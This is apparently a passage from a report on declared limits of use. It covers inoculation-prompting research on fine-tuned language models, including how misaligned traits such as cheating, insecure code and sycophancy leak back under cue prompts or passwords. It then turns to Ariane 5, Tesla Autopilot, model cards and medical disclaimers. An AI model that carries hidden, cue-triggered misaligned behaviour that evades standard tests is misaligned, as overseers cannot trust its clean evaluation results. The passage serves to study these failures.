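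The instruction can also describe a shortcut. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores in the training data but tended to have low scores in the test data. An instruction that stated the training pattern prevented most of the loss in accuracy that the shortcut would have caused.

In all these cases, the developer has to know the unwanted trait beforehand, sometimes in detail. The Alignment Forum post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes training on more realistic examples of cheating, where simple instructions failed. The only instruction that worked borrowed heavily from the prompt that had generated the data. Suppressing a trait may also fall short of what users need. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

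### Why requesting a trait might suppress it

Tan and colleagues propose that training on a trait puts less pressure on the model to change across all contexts if the context already explains the trait. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the raw score of each token in an example answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 2% in an ordinary context and 95% after an instruction to answer in Spanish. The push is proportional to 0.98 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so the instruction leaves the model little to learn about using Spanish.

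One experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers. If the prompts in this second stage named Alice, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob even when the training prompts named Alice.

Another result from Tan and colleagues fits less well. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls, and the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 10% to 25%. An instruction to love owls prevented the rise, but so did an instruction to hate them, even though that would hardly explain a preference for owls. They suspect that the model had learned to favour the word "owl" itself.

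Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for how much a trait grows when the instruction is absent:

change = k · (T\* − T_s)

Here *T\** is how often the training answers show the trait, and *T_s* is how often the original model shows it when given the instruction. The factor *k* is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. If every training answer cheats and *k* is 0.8, cheating on those prompts grows by at most 8 percentage points when the instruction already makes the original model cheat 90% of the time, and by at most 64 points when it does so only 20% of the time.

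The formula predicts that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training, the better it will suppress that trait afterwards. In four of five tests, the two effects had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the programming experiment with Qwen2-7B, the instructions protected the model even though none of them had made it cheat before training. Instructions can also fail to bring out a trait in models with safety training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this often happened with harmful traits, perhaps because the model refused.

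### Any fixed sentence can confine a trait

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that part of the effect of inoculation prompting may come from repeating the instruction, regardless of what it requests. If every training example contains the same sentence, the model may tie whatever it learns to that sentence. They call this conditionalisation, and it can confine wanted traits as well as unwanted ones to prompts that contain the sentence.

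To test this, they repeated seven earlier experiments and added irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. These sentences noticeably suppressed some of the learned traits in five experiments but not in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, and the remaining experiment was inconclusive. Ordinary inoculation instructions reduced the wanted trait along with the unwanted one in six of the seven.

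Their remedy is to reword the instruction, using up to several thousand versions, so that the model can't rely on one fixed sentence. This restored at least some of the wanted trait in five experiments, but in most of them the unwanted trait also came back to some extent.

The formula helps explain this trade-off. A fixed sentence lowers *k*, which affects every trait, while a relevant instruction raises *T_s* for the unwanted trait alone. Suppose the original model shows neither trait without an instruction, every training answer shows both, and a relevant instruction brings out the unwanted trait 60% of the time. With invented values of *k*, the trained model would show the traits this often:

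| Added to the training examples | *k* | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
| One relevant instruction | 0.3 | 30% | 12% |
| Many rewordings of that instruction | 0.8 | 80% | 32% |

A researcher who measured only the unwanted trait would credit the third row with an 88-point reduction, though an irrelevant sentence produces 70 of those points.

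Riché and Warncke think conditionalisation is only part of the explanation. They conclude that when inoculation works well, it mainly acts on the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model quickly learns during training to link that trait to a relevant instruction. This could also explain why unrelated instructions, such as ones about code style, did much worse than relevant ones in Wichers and colleagues' programming experiment. Riché and Warncke could not measure the size of each effect. They used one training run per result, and in several experiments the "wanted" trait was itself a narrow bad behaviour, such as giving poor medical advice, which makes the two traits hard to separate.

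### Prompts that bring the trait back

Conditionalisation also means that an inoculated model may still have the trait and show it in contexts that resemble training. Researchers use the term "leakage" for cases where the trait appears under prompts that do not request it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found leakage after inoculation on several datasets. Harmless prompts similar in form to the training instruction could trigger misaligned answers, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. Leakage was lower, but not zero, when the model trained on its own answers or on answers that included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which has used inoculation when training its production models.

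Dubiński and colleagues also revisited Betley and colleagues' control experiment with educational insecure code, which had seemed to cause no emergent misalignment. After the same training, GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the educational prompts. The educational framing had therefore confined at least some of the misalignment to prompts with those cues instead of preventing it.

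Models can learn a condition of use even without an added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then asked them ordinary questions with and without a request to format the answer like code. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five kinds of harmful advice and tested it with and without the training instruction.

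| Model and training data | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inoculated | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The last figure is partly expected, since the training instruction was an explicit request for bad behaviour. The first two are more worrying because a request for a certain format is innocent, and a developer who ran only the standard test would have seen almost nothing wrong.

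Kwon and colleagues wanted to predict which prompts bring a trait back. They recorded the model's hidden states just before it began to answer and measured how closely these matched the average hidden state on the inoculated training examples. They compared this with a standard measure of how similar two prompts are in meaning. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with how often a prompt restored the trait.

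| Trait and model | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Wording did not help predict the capital-letters trait. The comparison is somewhat biased towards hidden states, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer of the network where the correlation was highest. The results are also correlations from a single family of models, so they don't show that the matching hidden state causes the trait to return. A developer could still use the measure to decide which prompts to test first, but only among prompts that somebody has already thought of.

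### Showing where the trait should be absent

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) attribute both leakage and the loss of wanted traits to the same gap in the training data. If every example contains the instruction, none shows how the model should behave without it. Their method, stratified inoculation, fills this gap with a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

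1. Pick out the examples that are almost certainly clean.
2. Give these a variety of prompts that do not request the unwanted trait. Some are neutral, some are irrelevant facts, and some forbid the trait or ask for its opposite.
3. Give all the other examples the usual inoculation instruction.
4. Repeat the clean examples so that they make up a larger share of training.

In a typical run with 5,000 training positions, 250 distinct clean examples filled 1,250 positions, so each appeared about five times.

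In all six pairs of traits, stratified inoculation leaked less than ordinary inoculation, and on average it kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples while leaving the inoculation instruction on them helped less, so the varied prompts account for part of the gain. Average leakage was still higher than after training on clean data alone.

Leakage rose substantially when contaminated examples ended up among the clean ones by mistake, but inoculating a clean example did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it. The sorting mistakes in the experiments were random, whereas a real classifier might repeatedly miss the same subtle form of a trait.

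After stratified inoculation, a user can still elicit the unwanted trait by naming it. In the main tests of *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned when a user did this. The paper's own method, which replaces the trait's name with a specially trained token, reduced this to at most 8%, though one of the three models lost part of the wanted trait.

### How firm is a learned condition?

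A learned condition is much less reliable than an external check. A program that blocks a rule on wards where fewer than 12% of patients are ill always gives the same result for the same figure, and anyone can read the condition. A model's learned condition only changes how likely a behaviour is, and nobody can read its limits, so developers have to find them by testing. If a model gives no misaligned answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% for questions of that kind. But the GPT-4o model in the table above could easily pass such a test and still give misaligned answers 22% of the time when asked to format them like code.

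These experiments also use a different type of condition from most declared limits. In all of them, the model shows a trait when the prompt has certain features. A declared limit usually concerns a fact about the case, such as how common an illness is on a ward, and responding to certain wording does not establish whether that fact is true.

Training can still help with traits such as flattery or bad advice, which a filter can't easily recognise in every form. Inoculation makes these traits rarer in ordinary use. Dubiński and colleagues also think it may be worth using, as long as developers don't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that the trait is gone.

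The two approaches can also work together. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show the unwanted trait mainly when the instruction came with a password. Even the most effective wrong password brought out much less of the trait than the right one. Software outside the model could then delete the password from users' requests, a condition that a program can enforce exactly. This would block only the trigger the developer chose, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not search systematically for others.

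## Do declared limits prevent misapplication in practice?

A declared limit can prevent misapplication only if somebody writes it down, the next user receives it, and that user or a program acts on it. Accident investigations and audits have found failures at each step. The few experiments on whether people act on stated limits are small and found benefits in some tasks but not in others.

### The limit that stayed with Ariane 4

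The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because its guidance software depended on a limit that held only for Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traces how the project came to overlook that limit.

1. Before lift-off, a routine in the guidance unit works out which way is down and which way is north. Its results mean nothing once the rocket moves. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight anyway, so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the designers kept it so that both rockets would share the same software.
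2. Engineers found seven variables in the unit's software that could cause an error if they grew too large. They protected four. To keep the computer's workload under 80%, they left three unprotected, including the one related to horizontal speed. They reasoned that these three either had a physical limit or a large margin of safety.
3. The source code contained no direct reference to this reasoning. The project had so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption.
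4. The project's partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier therefore never tested the unit on that trajectory, and the simulations of the whole rocket used a software stand-in for the unit.
5. In flight, Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. After almost 37 seconds both guidance units, the active one and its backup, shut down. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

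The inquiry concluded that a "declaration of limitation" would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory, and that such declarations should be mandatory for critical equipment. This is plausible because the limit came from the number format, so an engineer could easily have stated it without knowing how large the variable would get on any rocket. A declaration helps only if somebody checks it, so the inquiry also recommended that reviewers receive every restriction on a piece of equipment's use, and that the team look for unstated assumptions in the code and check them against those restrictions.

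The evidence is stronger for testing than for declarations. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the guidance software in a simulation with the actual flight data. A similar test before the flight would have revealed the problem even if nobody had known which assumption to question.

### Autopilot outside its conditions

Tesla told drivers in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, was meant for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but they could switch it on elsewhere. Autopilot also included cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and as a Level 2 system it needed a driver's constant supervision. In 2017, after a Tesla driver in Florida died when the car hit a truck crossing its path, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they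 were designed for.

Six years later, a Tesla in Virginia hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviews 956 crashes, including this fatal one. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck something in its path, and 14 people died. Another 145 were losses of control on slippery roads, such as wet ones.

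Most of the frontal crashes were avoidable. In 59 of the 109 with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. In the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention, so a driver could pass the car's check without watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" among makers of Level 2 systems for combining weak driver monitoring with few restrictions on use. It also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much.

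These counts don't show whether driving with Autopilot was more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla's cars mostly reported crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, conceding in a filing quoted by NHTSA that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the remedy was a software update that added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. The update strengthened the warnings, but an attentive driver could still use Autosteer on roads it wasn't meant for.

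By January 2026, 98.8% of the 2.03 million recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024, the regulator opened an inquiry into the remedy after at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. With the camera covered, its testers found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Part of the remedy also required the owner to opt in, and the driver could reverse it, as F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reported. The 20 crashes alone can't show that the update failed, because we don't know how many would have happened without it.

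A judge ruled the name Autopilot misleading in December 2025, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Tesla 60 days to stop using it, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla ended Autopilot in the United States the next month. Its new cars come with cruise control but no lane keeping. Full Self-Driving, which also requires a driver's supervision, costs $99 a month, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*.

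Regulators are now examining a different limit of Full Self-Driving, its cameras' ability to see. In March 2026, NHTSA moved its investigation to a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Investigators will study whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver (NHTSA, 2026).

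### Model cards without a limitations section

Many developers of AI models never write down any limits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card. The researchers searched these cards for keywords that mark each standard section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
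|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |

Only about 7% of all models, including those without a card, had a limitations section. Models with cards accounted for 90% of downloads, so the typical user was better off than that figure suggests. But even among the 100 most downloaded models, most cards had no limitations section, and the share of cards with one was falling.

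A limitations section may also contain little that a user can apply. In the top 100, 89% of these sections included a disclaimer, typically that the model is "not intended for production" or is not a diagnostic tool. Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't tell a user which inputs cause trouble. Some cards gave a maximum input length, such as 1,024 tokens, which a program can check. Only 8% of sections on a model's uses warned against particular misuses.

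A newer audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found that roughly 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards mentioned out-of-scope uses. Many also mentioned limitations, but few described them in any depth. The two audits used different samples and categories, so the higher figure doesn't show that developers have improved.

Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of writing model cards. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which took about 40 minutes per card. They then compared downloads of these models with those of 92 similar models over the three weeks before and after the cards were added. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately. This suggests that developers have a reason to write cards, but the experiment didn't measure whether users chose more suitable models or misused them less.

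### Medical disclaimers in AI answers

AI developers can also remove a warning that users once saw. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace medical advice.

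| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5, so a changing mix of companies doesn't explain the whole decline.

Sharma and colleagues report that models included disclaimers in 19.6% of their answers to questions about medical images in 2023, and in 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks wrong, because a simple average over that year's four models and three types of image is about 10%. Three of the models gave almost no disclaimers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

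The old disclaimers were a poor guide to risk even when they were common. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer for a case and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

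Models that have stopped describing their own limits may still send people to a doctor. Sharma and colleagues did not count that advice as a disclaimer, but *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) did. This second study gave four models 227 real patients' questions in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers included advice to consult a professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second contained an explicit or urgent referral.

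Referrals were more urgent in more serious cases, as useful warnings should be. But for a third of the questions, self-care or a later check-up would have been enough, and three of the models usually told those patients to see a professional too. If nearly every answer contains the same advice, patients can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

The rates also depend on what researchers ask. GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 97% of its answers about hip X-rays in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, while Sharma and colleagues found one in at most 12% of the model's answers about mammograms. For newer models, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions about back pain but in only 28% of answers about images, a figure based on just 50 answers.

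### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some declared limits compulsory. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. They must also give the system's expected lifetime, which the usual forms of declared limit omit. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to take steps to follow the instructions.

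The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on misuse.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, which it infers from the maker's labelling, advertising and other evidence of the maker's intent. A maker generally needs a new authorisation to sell the device for a substantially different purpose. This limit restricts doctors much less, since they may generally use an authorised device in ways its label doesn't cover.

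The FDA uses a narrower term, context of use, in draft guidance from January 2025 on AI models that support decisions about drugs. A context of use is a model's specific role and scope in answering a particular question. The developer has to show that the model is credible for that role, so evidence from one context doesn't automatically count in another. However, the Epic sepsis score showed that a prediction model can spread through hospitals without such a check on whether it suits their patients.

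### Do people act on a stated limit?

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether declared limits prevent misapplication. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw both the answers and, on certain types of case, a notice of how often the AI was wrong on that type. Each person judged 30 cases, made up of 20 ordinary cases and two groups of five on which the AI was weak. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 19 of the ordinary cases, two cases in one weak group and one in the other.

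People with the AI and the notices were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews and 8 points more accurate on birds than people who worked alone, but they were no better on satellite images. These gains combine the effects of the AI and the notices. Adding notices to the AI made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

The notices also had little effect on the cases they were about. Each of the three tasks had two groups of cases where the AI was weak, and the notices significantly improved accuracy in only one of these six groups, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without the notices did worse on those birds than people working alone, and adding the notices removed that harm. With about 25 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits in the other five groups.

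The results for fake reviews show why a warning may not be enough. A review is either genuine or fake, so participants could have got seven of the ten flagged cases right by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, but they did no better on those cases than people without notices. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. In the woodpecker task, participants could judge by looking. A declared limit may likewise do little good unless the user has another workable way to decide.

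Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary tested a medical disclaimer in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021). Each of 32 people asked four simulated voice assistants about medicines, and every assistant gave advice that would be harmful in that situation. Half of the answers ended with a disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%).

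That is a large effect, but in 42% of all trials people still said they would follow the harmful advice. Bickmore and colleagues report that people followed the advice less often when the assistant garbled their question while repeating it back, but they report no such reduction from the disclaimer. A sign that a particular answer might be wrong may therefore work better than a standard warning. The study measured only what people said they would do after hearing the disclaimer for the first time. Some participants dismissed it as legal self-protection, and others expected to ignore it if they heard it every time.

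Information about a model can increase misplaced trust. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants could watch videos about a model that identified animals or compared the sizes of crowds. Those who watched followed its recommendations more often and did no better than the others when the recommendations were wrong. The model's stated accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% on different parts of the tasks, but people did not trust it more where it was more accurate. Participants chose whether to watch, so some of the difference may be because those who watched were already more inclined to use the model.

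*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends stating a model's limitations and adding small obstacles, such as an extra click before a user accepts an answer, as measures that may help. None of the three experiments followed people in their ordinary work, where they would see the same limits repeatedly and have deadlines to meet.

For language models, the evidence is just as indirect. In the study of the car-wash question, stating the relevant constraint helped some models, but they had to notice a fact about an everyday situation rather than decide whether a learned rule still applied. The experiment Zhang and Lin proposed for agents' notes would be the closest test, but they have not run it, so how much written conditions help is unknown for agents too.
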